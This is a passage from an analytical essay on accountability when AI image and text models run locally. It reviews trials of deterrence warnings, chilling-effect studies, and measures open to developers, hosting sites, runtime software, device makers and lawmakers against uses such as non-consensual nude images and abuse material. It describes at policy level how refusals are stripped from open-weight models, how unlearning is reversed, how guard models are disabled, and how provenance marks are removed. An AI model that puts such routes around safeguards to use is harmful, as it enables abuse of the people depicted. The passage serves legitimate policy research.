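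Sharers make up a tenth of the offenders but more than two-thirds of the cases, so a researcher who read only the case files would wrongly conclude that most people who make such images also distribute them. The nine private offenders would also mislead the researcher, because the police found them through other suspected crimes. Private misuse would therefore seem to usually come with a wider criminal history, which would exaggerate the selection effect.

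Older research shows that the courts can miss many offenders even when a victim could report them. *Repeat rape and multiple offending among undetected rapists* (2002) pooled four samples totalling 1,882 men. When asked about their behaviour, 120 of them described acts that met the legal definition of rape or attempted rape, but they had never been prosecuted for them. Most had done it more than once. A person who generates an image of someone who never learns of it should be even harder to detect.

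Even well-known incidents can be missing from criminal statistics because of the perpetrators' age. In September 2023, teenage boys in the Spanish region of Extremadura used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make fake nude pictures of dozens of girls from their school. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido call the incident probably Spain's most important to date. They note that some of the boys in cases like this were under 14, too young to be criminally responsible in Spain. The boys in Extremadura used an online bot rather than a model of their own, and their pictures showed so many classmates that the incident was very unlikely to stay secret.

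Court cases also can't show a rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many people run local models or how many of them the police have investigated. A rise in prosecutions could mean more offending, better detection or a new law that makes more acts criminal.

File dates on seized computers could help show whether a defendant began offending before he installed an image model. If he had already collected abuse material for years, the model didn't turn him into an offender, though it may have led him to offend more. If investigators found no sign of earlier interest, the case that the model led him to offend would be stronger, though he could have deleted the evidence or used another device. Researchers would need these dates for a large number of defendants, and the sample would still include only people who were caught.

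## Trials of warnings, logging and audit notices

Randomised trials come closer than surveys or court cases to showing what a particular person would have done after a warning, because researchers can warn some people at the moment of temptation and not others, then count how many in each group go ahead. Moving to a local model is roughly the reverse of adding a warning. If removing a warning had exactly the opposite effect to adding one, these trials would give a rough value for T, the factor by which moving changes people's attempt rate.

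### A decoy website for young men

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by a team in Australia. Researchers can't ethically offer people illegal images, so the team used "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. They built a working fitness website and placed an advertisement on it for a pornography site that didn't exist. Visitors, who were probably mostly men aged 18 to 30, didn't know they were in an experiment. The team randomly assigned 419 people who clicked the advertisement either to go straight to the fake site's entrance or to see one of four warnings first. Anyone who then clicked "enter" saw a maintenance notice.

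One of the four warnings said that police might use IP addresses to track users, and another said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The remaining two cited health professionals on possible harm to the viewer or to the women shown. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reported on three more groups. One saw the police message with a picture of an arrest. The other two saw an offer of help for people concerned about their pornography use, one with a picture and one without.

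*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second trial, which advertised free pornography to men in exchange for uploading a sexual image of a woman. Its warnings, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

| Trial | Warning | People | Clicked "enter" |
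|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | None | 100 | 73% |
| Viewing | Harm to the viewer or the women shown (two groups) | 139 | Up to 62% |
| Viewing | Police may trace users | 81 | 51% |
| Viewing | May be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Viewing | Police may trace users, with picture of an arrest | 117 | 35% |
| Viewing | Offer of help | 120 | 40% |
| Viewing | Offer of help, with picture | 137 | 47% |
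| Sharing | None | 102 | 60% |
| Sharing | Sharing is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| Sharing | Sharing is a crime, with animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |

Both enforcement messages clearly reduced the share who went on. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* that the harm messages had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable. But this doesn't establish that threats work better than appeals to harm, because even the weaker harm message was only about 13 percentage points behind the two enforcement messages combined, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to +27 points.

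Fear of the police can't explain the whole effect of a warning, because offers of help, which contained no threat, worked about as well as the police messages. When the messages had no picture, 40% of people went on after an offer of help and 51% after a police message. When they had a picture, the figures were 47% and 35%.

The results in the table are not fully independent. *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, a review by Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, compares the groups in both viewing papers with the same 100 unwarned visitors. If those 100 were unusually keen, every viewing message would look more effective than it was. The sharing trial had its own comparison group and found somewhat smaller effects. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, calls the warnings "Effective", but for the viewing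 trial it considered only the illegality message, which did best of the first four.

Warned visitors also had an extra page to get past. In the sharing trial, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text warning continued to the entrance, and 76 of those (78%) clicked "enter", compared with 64% of unwarned visitors who reached the entrance. The warning page had filtered out less determined visitors, but a blank page might have filtered out some of them too. No group saw an extra page without a warning, so the trials can't separate the effect of the words from that of the interruption.

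The unwarned rate was between about 1.4 times (60% against 43%) and 2.1 times (73% against 35%) the warned rate. As values of T, these ratios apply at best to a one-click act by someone who has just seen a warning. Hosted chatbots don't normally warn users about the police before each prompt, so someone who switches from one to a local model loses a much weaker cue than the warnings in these trials.

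The warnings in the viewing trial were not backed by any real penalty. The researchers recorded the IP addresses of both warned and unwarned visitors and had no plan to report anyone. But the threat was believable, because the police can often trace visitors to an ordinary website. A message about IP addresses would be obviously false to a user who knows the machine is offline. Prichard and colleagues cite a study in which teenagers rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, perhaps because the teenagers knew more about technology. People who can install a local model are likely to be sceptical too.

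Other warnings don't depend on an observer. The review by Prichard and colleagues describes a trial in which Silic and Back tried to stop people installing malicious software. Only 10% of people abandoned the installation without a warning, compared with 34% of those warned that the software broke security policy, 44% of those warned that it was illegal and that use was monitored, and 63% of those warned that it could harm them. People have reason to heed a danger to themselves even in complete privacy. For example, a local model could truthfully warn that a mixture might explode in the user's kitchen, although warnings of this kind would do little to discourage fraud.

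### Millions of searches on Pornhub

In February 2021 Pornhub began showing its British users a warning when they searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse. The warning said that such material was illegal and referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a scripted chatbot that could direct people to the same helpline.

Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot was introduced. It was 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for a month. At first sight, this suggests that the chatbot reduced such searches by about a fifth and that some of them returned while it was off.

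However, the data begin five months after the warning first appeared, so they can't show how searches changed when it was introduced. The evaluation also had no comparison group that never saw the chatbot. News coverage or a change in who used the site could have reduced the searches, and Pornhub had reworded the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share of banned searches did not differ significantly from its level with the warning alone. This is evidence against a lasting effect, though the final period was short.

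In the evaluation, almost 82% of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. That figure doesn't measure how many people the warning deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see a warning. Sixty would never have repeated the search, 20 leave to look on another site, 2 give up because of the warning, and 18 search again. In the site's records, 82% would appear to have stopped, although the warning deterred only 2%.

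Sessions also can't be counted as individual people, because Pornhub identified them by a browser cookie, and someone who came back in a private window or on another device looked like a new visitor. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people may have continued searching elsewhere. Anyone who did is in the most important group for those worried about local models, but a site's own records can't show where they went.

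Some people stayed after the warning and watched something legal. In 37% of the warned sessions, the user began with a banned search, which suggests that many had come for that material. These users watched about as many videos as other warned users, so the site may have replaced an illegal interest with a legal one for at least some of them. A local image model that refuses nothing does not steer users towards a legal substitute.

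Few people sought help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Some callers were panicking because they feared they were on a watch list or would go to jail, even though the service had promised anonymity. An offer of help can evidently frighten people by showing that someone has noticed what they typed. This may partly explain why the help messages on the decoy site worked as well as the police ones.

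### A comparison group on Google

Google had shown a box about illegal material above the results of such searches since 2013. In February 2025 it changed the box in several countries. The old version mainly told people where to report abuse material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapeutic services.

Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with about 370,000 in five countries that had no box before or after the change. Afterwards, the share of sessions with a second such search in the nine countries was 3.8 percentage points lower than the trend in the comparison countries would have predicted. Among European countries alone, the difference was 5.6 points.

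This is stronger evidence than Pornhub's because it accounts for changes that affected both groups of countries. However, the arrest of a former Danish politician in March 2025 prompted many searches out of curiosity in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, and disturbed the results for about two weeks. The study, led by Google employees, measured what a better warning added to an existing one, so the effect of having any warning at all could be considerably larger.

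As on Pornhub, the data can't show whether people who stopped searching on Google continued somewhere else.

### Warnings where tracing is implausible

Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for hidden sites on Tor. Its users have good reason to think nobody can trace them, so of these trials, this one comes closest to testing a warning on a private machine. Ahmia blocks searches for abuse material and shows a page with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in late 2025, it rotated eight new messages and a neutral one. Some warned of arrest, and others described the harm to children, the user's own distress or how easy it was to get help.

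On seven of those days, Ahmia chose the message at random for each banned search. The neutral message led to a click on a help link 12.2% of the time. All eight of the others led to more clicks. The most effective said that searching for and viewing such images adds to the harm done to children, and its odds ratio of 1.76 implies a click rate of about 20%. Messages about arrest were moderately effective.

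This ranking differs from the one on the decoy site, where harm messages did worst. However, one trial measured clicks on a help link and the other measured whether users gave up a search. The rankings may also differ because anonymity on Tor weakens a threat of arrest but doesn't make harm to a child any less real. In the terms used earlier for deterrence, a harm message affects *k*, the discomfort of doing something one believes to be wrong, which a user still feels on a private machine.

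The messages made no detectable difference to how often people searched for banned terms. About 16% of all searches triggered a warning, and this share didn't change measurably when the campaign started or from one message to another. But Ahmia already showed a warning before the campaign, so the study can't show that warnings have no deterrent effect on Tor. It suggests only that changing the wording has little effect. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so searches by newcomers could also have masked a small change in repeat searches.

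Even Ahmia's users have less privacy than someone running a local model. The search engine receives their searches and blocks banned ones, although it can't identify who sent them. With an uncensored local model, nobody else receives the prompts and the model doesn't refuse them.

### Reminders on a workplace screen

Office workers, like local users, often have access to much more than they should use. A hospital clerk may be able to open any patient's file, so only the clerk's restraint stops them from looking up a famous patient. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2013), in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems*, proposed that software design could strengthen this restraint by making employees feel that they might have to explain their actions.

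They tested the idea with a factorial survey, which presents people with invented situations and varies several details at once. A later test, by Vance (2015), in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, used pictures of a records system that held sensitive information. Four kinds of cue appeared in different combinations:

- signs that the system knew who the user was;
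- signs that it logged what the user did;
- signs that someone would audit those logs;
- signs that other people were present.

The cues made users feel more accountable, and this in turn reduced their intention to open records against the rules.

The study measured employees' stated intentions and did not count how many records they actually opened without permission. Reminding people on screen that they are identifiable might also make them answer more cautiously without changing what they would do, perhaps especially when the question is about breaking their own employer's rules. The cues would then look more effective than they are.

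An employer can also discipline or dismiss someone, so the cues pointed to a credible sanction. Vance distinguishes the approach from deterrence theory, which holds that a more certain penalty deters better but doesn't explain how to make it seem more certain. Accountability theory identifies factors that a designer can change, such as whether users feel identifiable or expect someone to evaluate them.

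Nearly all of those parts are missing on a private machine. The computer may store its owner's name, but nobody reads the log or asks for an explanation. A local program could still show users a history of their own prompts. Any effect would have to come from self-image, as with the students who cheated less in front of a mirror.

### What people stopped reading after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet. The monitoring was already happening, so his disclosures mainly changed what people knew about it. The episode is therefore a rough test of how believing they are watched affects people's lawful behaviour.

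Traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorist groups and their methods fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden revelations, according to research by Jon Penney summarised in Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). The fall was larger for subjects that survey respondents had rated as especially private. Penney examined monthly views for 48 topics on a US government list, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*.

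Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's public data to study 282 search terms in eleven countries. They asked people to rate how sensitive each term was. Searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by about 10%.

Neither study could randomly assign who learned about the surveillance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have briefly increased interest in terrorism, in which case some of the fall in Wikipedia traffic would have happened anyway. The bombing is a weaker explanation for a fall concentrated in sensitive topics, or for the results of Marthews and Tucker's comparison of many terms across several countries. Some people therefore probably did hold back, but the 30% estimate may be too high.

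Reading an encyclopedia wasn't a crime, and readers had little reason to expect a penalty. If they held back anyway, a vague sense of being watched can be enough to discourage people, at least for a while. By the same reaction, monitoring would discourage innocent users of AI from asking lawful questions. If people would otherwise ask a hosted chatbot 1,000 lawful but sensitive questions and make 10 attempts to do harm, a monitoring notice that reduced both by 30% would prevent 3 harmful attempts and 300 lawful questions.

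If the same people then moved to a private model and lost all their caution, both totals would rise by 43%, back to their earlier levels. A count of alarming prompts would rise by hundreds, nearly all of them harmless.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants worried about surveillance and criminalisation. They often thought chatbots posed a greater privacy risk than search engines or period-tracking apps, partly because users reveal more detail in a conversation. A stronger warning might send such users to local models, which would lower S, the movers' earlier attempt rate relative to the average.

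People could also react more strongly to a notice on a chatbot than they did to Snowden's disclosures. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* rated their chats as more sensitive than the contents of their emails or their social media posts.

### Warnings inside an AI chat

No published experiment seems to have told a randomly chosen group of people that an AI chat is monitored, then counted their harmful requests. None seems to have tested whether a warning attached to a refusal makes people stop, reword the request or go to another tool.

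*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop. It recommends that a refusal acknowledge the person's point of view and offer another way forward. That might keep someone in distress talking, but it might not dissuade a fraudster, who would still want the fraudulent email.

The Pornhub chatbot often responded badly when people typed their own messages instead of pressing its buttons. About a fifth of users did this, and evaluators judged that it had responded appropriately in only about half of the typed conversations they read. Some users swore at it or insisted they had done nothing wrong. A novelist whose murder scene set off a police warning might be just as annoyed and install a local model as a result.

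The ChatGPT warning screen introduced in November 2026 for people who seek sexualised material about children could eventually provide better evidence. But it comes with a 24-hour suspension, which should reduce the number of requests even if the warning deters nobody. Some users may also make these requests to an uncensored model instead, and OpenAI's logs would look the same as if they had given up.

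On a local model, the effect of a warning should depend on what it says. A threat to report the user would be empty, but an unmodified model could still refuse, explain who would get hurt and suggest where to find help. The decoy site and Ahmia give some reason to think that such messages would influence people who don't expect to be caught. If so, T should be lower for local models that still refuse than for uncensored ones. Someone who deliberately installs an uncensored model has usually chosen to do without those messages.

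## Where accountability can attach to open-weight models

Even someone who installs an uncensored model relies on the developer who trained it, the website that hosted it, and the programmer who wrote the software that runs it. Each of them could restore some of what local use removes: identifiability, observation, the risk of a penalty, refusal by the model, or an audience. So could the maker of the computer, the platforms where people share what they make with the model, and the courts.

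### What a developer can do before release

Once a developer has released a model, any safeguard has to work without monitoring. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make the finished model hard to alter.

Filtering training data works better for some harms than for others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that removing data about a whole field of science or engineering can give a model more durable safeguards, while removing examples of simple tendencies such as toxic language does not. Filtering might therefore obstruct someone who wants help with a biological weapon much more than someone who wants a cruel message or a scam email. The results also depend on how developers filter, since one group found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Tse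 and colleagues point out that a user can also give a filtered model the missing information in a prompt.

Attempts to make models hard to alter have mostly failed. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tampered with all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Some developers use "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says people can reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues expect every such safeguard to fail under enough retraining, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Once one person has done that work, everyone else can download the result.

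These measures partly restore refusal and raise e, the effort an attempt takes, but nobody finds out who tried to get past them. A determined user can usually find another model or restore what the developer removed.

Filtering training data doesn't reduce users' privacy, but it can make the model less useful. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that added less than 1% to the computing needed for training but removed many harmless documents. Filtering is especially awkward for computer security because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

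### The site where people download models

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how they describe it and which accounts download it, but not what people type into it once they have downloaded it.

Publishers on Hugging Face can require people to sign in, share their contact details and accept terms before they download a model. This makes people somewhat identifiable, much like the accountable anonymity of a Naver account, but only when they download the model. The terms are a weak restraint, because people often modify a model and upload it again. Tse and colleagues report that these new versions don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use, so the next person to download one may never see them.

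The site can also remove models built for abuse, but 10a Labs found that removing an original makes little difference to supply once other people have copied it. One account had published 192 original uncensored models, and other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies, which would remain if the site deleted the originals.

Three accounts made just over half of all the copies, so action against repeat uploaders should affect more of the supply. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist. Another takes requests from users, so if Hugging Face banned it, somebody else might well meet the demand. The third has published more than 26,000 models, most of which are not uncensored, so banning it outright would remove thousands of ordinary models.

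Making a model harder to find may reduce its use even if copies survive. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs counted, mainly because people can install it from Ollama's library with a single command. If Ollama dropped Dolphin, the files would still exist, but fewer people would come across them. But this evidence comes from programmers choosing a model for their software, and people who want to do harm may search harder.

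A hosting site could also show a warning when someone searches for a model that undresses people in photos. Search engines' warnings seem to have modest effects. Unlike a program on a private machine, a hosting site can truthfully tell signed-in users that it can identify the account used for the search.

A determined user can get the same files elsewhere. The main privacy drawback is the download record, which would list novelists and safety researchers alongside criminals. No published study appears to have measured whether sign-in rules or removals change the number of attempts at misuse, so the case for them rests on general evidence about how small obstacles affect behavior.

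### The program that runs the model

Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio handle every prompt, but their makers normally don't see the prompts when a model runs locally. Such a program could display a notice when someone loads an uncensored model, or run a second model that checks prompts and answers. Tse and colleagues think these "guard models" can prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, even though anyone who has the weights can easily disable them.

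The program could also keep a log. If only the user can read it, the log does not let anyone else see how the model is used, and it does not restore the risk of a penalty.

Running a model locally needn't remove accountability within an organisation, because the employer can still read the logs. A hospital, for example, could run a model on its own computers so that no outside company sees its patients' details, and still hold staff responsible for what they type. In Vance's experiments, visible signs of logging and auditing reduced people's intention to open records improperly. These results are more relevant to workplaces than to someone running a model at home.

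A determined user at home can switch to a program without notices or logs. For everyone else, the log is a privacy risk, because a thief or an abusive partner who gets into the computer could read it. Some applications already store prompts as plain text, so an encrypted log that users can delete might improve their privacy.

### The computer or phone

A device can check pictures no matter which program made them. It matters a great deal whether only the user learns the result or someone else does too.

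Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive. The phone blurs the picture and offers help, and Apple doesn't learn the result. A similar check could run when someone saves an altered nude picture, and ask them whether the person in it had agreed. This would restore a reminder about consent, but nobody would be observing the user.

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for phones to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. After enough matches, Apple's staff would review the pictures and report the user. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could later demand searches for other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

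Even a very accurate check would flag many innocent people if it ran on everyone's files. As an invented example, suppose it scans a million computers with 10,000 pictures each and wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million. About 9,900 innocent owners would have at least one picture flagged. If 1,000 owners have abuse images and the check catches 900 of those owners, more than nine in ten of the people it flags would be innocent.

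Requiring two flagged pictures before anyone acts would reduce the number of innocent owners affected to about 50 if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because a parent with one bath-time photograph probably has dozens. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged pictures he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

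Fingerprint matching also works poorly for pictures made with local models, because a new picture matches nothing on the list. To detect it, the device would have to classify its content, which is more error-prone than finding a copy of a known file.

Searches based on suspicion affect far fewer people than checking everyone's files. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, customs officers at the border can require someone to unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect that it holds child sexual abuse material, and refusing is an offence. This restores some risk of a penalty, though it depends on officers having good grounds for suspicion.

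A determined user can choose a device that doesn't run the checks, while everyone else would risk having their files misjudged and the scanning later expanded. Of these measures, general scanning has the greatest drawbacks and the least certain benefit.

### When something leaves the machine

Most of the missing restraints return once someone shares what they made. Recipients can object, and the platform can link the post to an account, delete the post or ban the user. The person in a fake picture may also find out and complain.

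Platforms can recognise some AI-made pictures by provenance marks, which are labels or hidden signals that identify the material as artificial. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Since 2 December, the marking duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

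These marks do little to make the user accountable, because they show that a picture is artificial but don't identify who made it. Someone who sees a fake nude of herself already knows it is fake. Local users can also remove the marks, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can forge them. A mark that identified the user would restore more accountability, but it would also expose an activist who made a satirical picture of a dictator.

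Reports by victims are more useful because they start with a person who has suffered harm. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a new British duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply. Fast removal limits the harm, but the person responsible for the image faces no penalty unless the platform or the police act against them. Short deadlines may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures without checking the complaint.

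A determined user can post from an account that is hard to trace, or share only with people who won't complain. Someone who keeps a picture private avoids this control entirely, though the person in it then suffers no public humiliation. How well the control works also depends on the type of harm. A scam email has to reach its victim, who can report it, but someone planning an attack may share nothing beforehand.

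### The law in late 2026

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, set out in full in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

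Supplying such a system is illegal in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to produce this material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from this ban, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. The ban therefore applies to someone who publishes a free undressing tool as well as to a company that sells one.

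The ban's meaning is less clear for a general image model with open weights. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, and someone else may then remove the refusals with a simple tool. Regulators will have to decide whether removing them counts as a significant modification. The regulation requires corrections only if they are reasonable given how the developer released the system, so presumably nobody has to recall files already on other people's computers.

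The ban also covers using a system for this purpose, but the AI Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Someone who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph therefore doesn't breach the ban, though they may break a national criminal law.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools spreading. One day is too short to judge the ban, but a large fine does little to deter operators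 who think nobody will find them.

British law covers more of what individuals do. *Non-consensual intimate images*, by the law firm JMW, describes an offence, introduced in early 2026, of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of someone without their consent. Sharing or threatening to share such an image is also a crime.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, adds offences concerning image generators. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* lists making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images, with limited exceptions and defences. It also lists making, adapting, supplying or offering a generator of adults' intimate images. In late August, the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the offence on child abuse image generators as "prospective", meaning not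 yet in force.

The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't cover making an image and keeping it private. Separate federal laws cover child abuse images.

| Act | EU ban | UK offences | US Take It Down Act |
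|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a tool | Banned if meant for this, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards | Offences for both kinds of image generator | Not covered |
| Having a tool at home | Not covered | Offence for child abuse image generators, not in force in late August 2026 | Not covered |
| Making a fake picture of an adult at home | Not covered | Offence | Not covered |
| Sharing that picture privately or publicly | Not covered for private individuals | Offence | Offence to publish it |

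Laws restore the risk of a penalty but don't make misuse easier to observe, so the chance of getting caught, p, stays low for a careful user. Making it an offence to possess a tool could help once the police have a computer, because they could charge its owner without proving which pictures the tool had made. Broad possession offences also create risks for researchers who test models. The EU rules address this by permitting testing for abuse material where national law gives the testers a defence.

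### Someone who is only curious

Dan, a hypothetical 20-year-old student, wonders what an adult classmate would look like undressed. He has a photograph of her and half an hour to spare. He doesn't want to hurt her and thinks of it as a harmless experiment.

A student might try to make a nude picture of a classmate with a model on his own computer. If the model's developers had kept nude pictures out of its training data, his first attempt might fail, and he might lose interest. If he looked for another model, the hosting site might have removed the ones obviously meant for such pictures and might require him to sign in. A warning there might make him think about the classmate for the first time. The program that runs the model could also display a notice, and his computer could prompt him to say whether she had agreed to the picture.

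Each of these would be easy to ignore, but Dan isn't very determined. Suppose 100 people like him meet three such obstacles, and each stops 20% of those who reach it. The number who continue falls from 100 to 80, then 64, then about 51. The real fall would probably be smaller, because people who ignore one warning are more likely to ignore the next.

If he sends the picture to friends, one of them may object or tell the classmate, who can then report his account. If he keeps it, she will probably never know. In Britain, making the picture is a crime, though he is unlikely to be prosecuted. The law could still influence him, because it is harder to think of something as a harmless experiment after learning that it is a crime.

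Most people like Dan would probably never install a local model, because an undressing website is quicker. While those sites stay open, obstacles to using local models will have little effect on casual users. Closing the sites would have more effect, and probably only a few of the people it stopped would set up a model themselves.

### Someone who is already committed

Erik, also invented, has collected child abuse images for years and wants to make more. He has plenty of time and expects to go to prison if the police search his home.

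Safeguards in future models would barely affect someone determined to misuse one, because older models without them are already in circulation. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse material. If a hosting site removed a model, this person would look for a copy elsewhere. They would ignore notices and turn off any log they knew about. If three obstacles each stopped 2% of such people, about 94 out of 100 would continue.

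A fingerprint check on his device could detect the older pictures in his collection but not the ones he had just made. He might also avoid devices that run such checks.

Trading images carries a greater risk for him, because it involves other people. A platform could report his account, the police could arrest someone he traded with, or an undercover officer could pose as a buyer. A search of his computer could then uncover the local model too. Once Britain's possession offence is in force, he could face a charge for having the tool even if he had deleted the pictures.

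For Erik, accountability mostly comes after the offence. It may lead to a conviction and prevent further crimes, but it probably won't stop the first attempt on a local model.

### Privacy, displacement and lawful use

Many people use a private model to think. A novelist may plot a fictional murder, and someone frightened by their own fantasies may describe them to a model because they can't face telling a person. If computers reported alarming prompts, these people would have to consider how each sentence might look to a stranger. The fall in lawful reading after the Snowden revelations suggests that many others would also hold back.

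Some courts have given this concern legal weight. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films at home. The Court later allowed states to punish possession of child pornography because of the harm to the children in it.

This is a strong argument against scanning everyone's files or requiring programs to send their logs to someone else. It is a much weaker argument against removing an undressing model from a website or prosecuting someone who posts a fake nude, because neither requires anyone to read private prompts. Under the EU regulation, people may also use a system without safeguards for a lawful purpose, and the ban doesn't cover material they produce by accident.

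The British offence of creating an image is a harder case, because the police can often prove it only by searching a private computer. Requiring reasonable suspicion of a particular person before a search limits the intrusion. Hosting sites could limit the data they hold on users by checking people who upload hundreds of models more carefully than people who download one, and by deleting download records quickly.

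Another objection is that restrictions push people towards places outsiders can't see. Researchers could count uncensored models because people had published them openly. If Hugging Face removed them all, some users would get them from private groups that offer no warnings and may teach newcomers worse things.

But displacement is seldom complete. Suppose that 1,000 people use a public collection of undressing models and make 500 attempts a month. The site closes the collection, and 300 of them move to a private group, where they make 400 attempts a month. The monthly rate per user rises from 0.5 to 1.33, but the total falls by 20%. The closure could still do harm if the group drew its members into more serious offences. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people into the private group, which is very difficult once they are hiding.

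Private use also has large benefits. Sokhansanj describes local models that remove patients' names from radiology reports, and offline chatbots that help people manage high blood pressure. Activists can use a local model without a company or government logging their prompts. Hosted services can refuse legitimate questions about politics or education because their restrictions are too broad.

Rules aimed at tools built for abuse would hardly affect lawful users. Filtering the training data could harm them more, because it withholds knowledge from every user, including a hospital or security team that needs it. The case for filtering is therefore strongest where the possible harm is severe and few people have a lawful use for the knowledge, as with some details of biological weapons.
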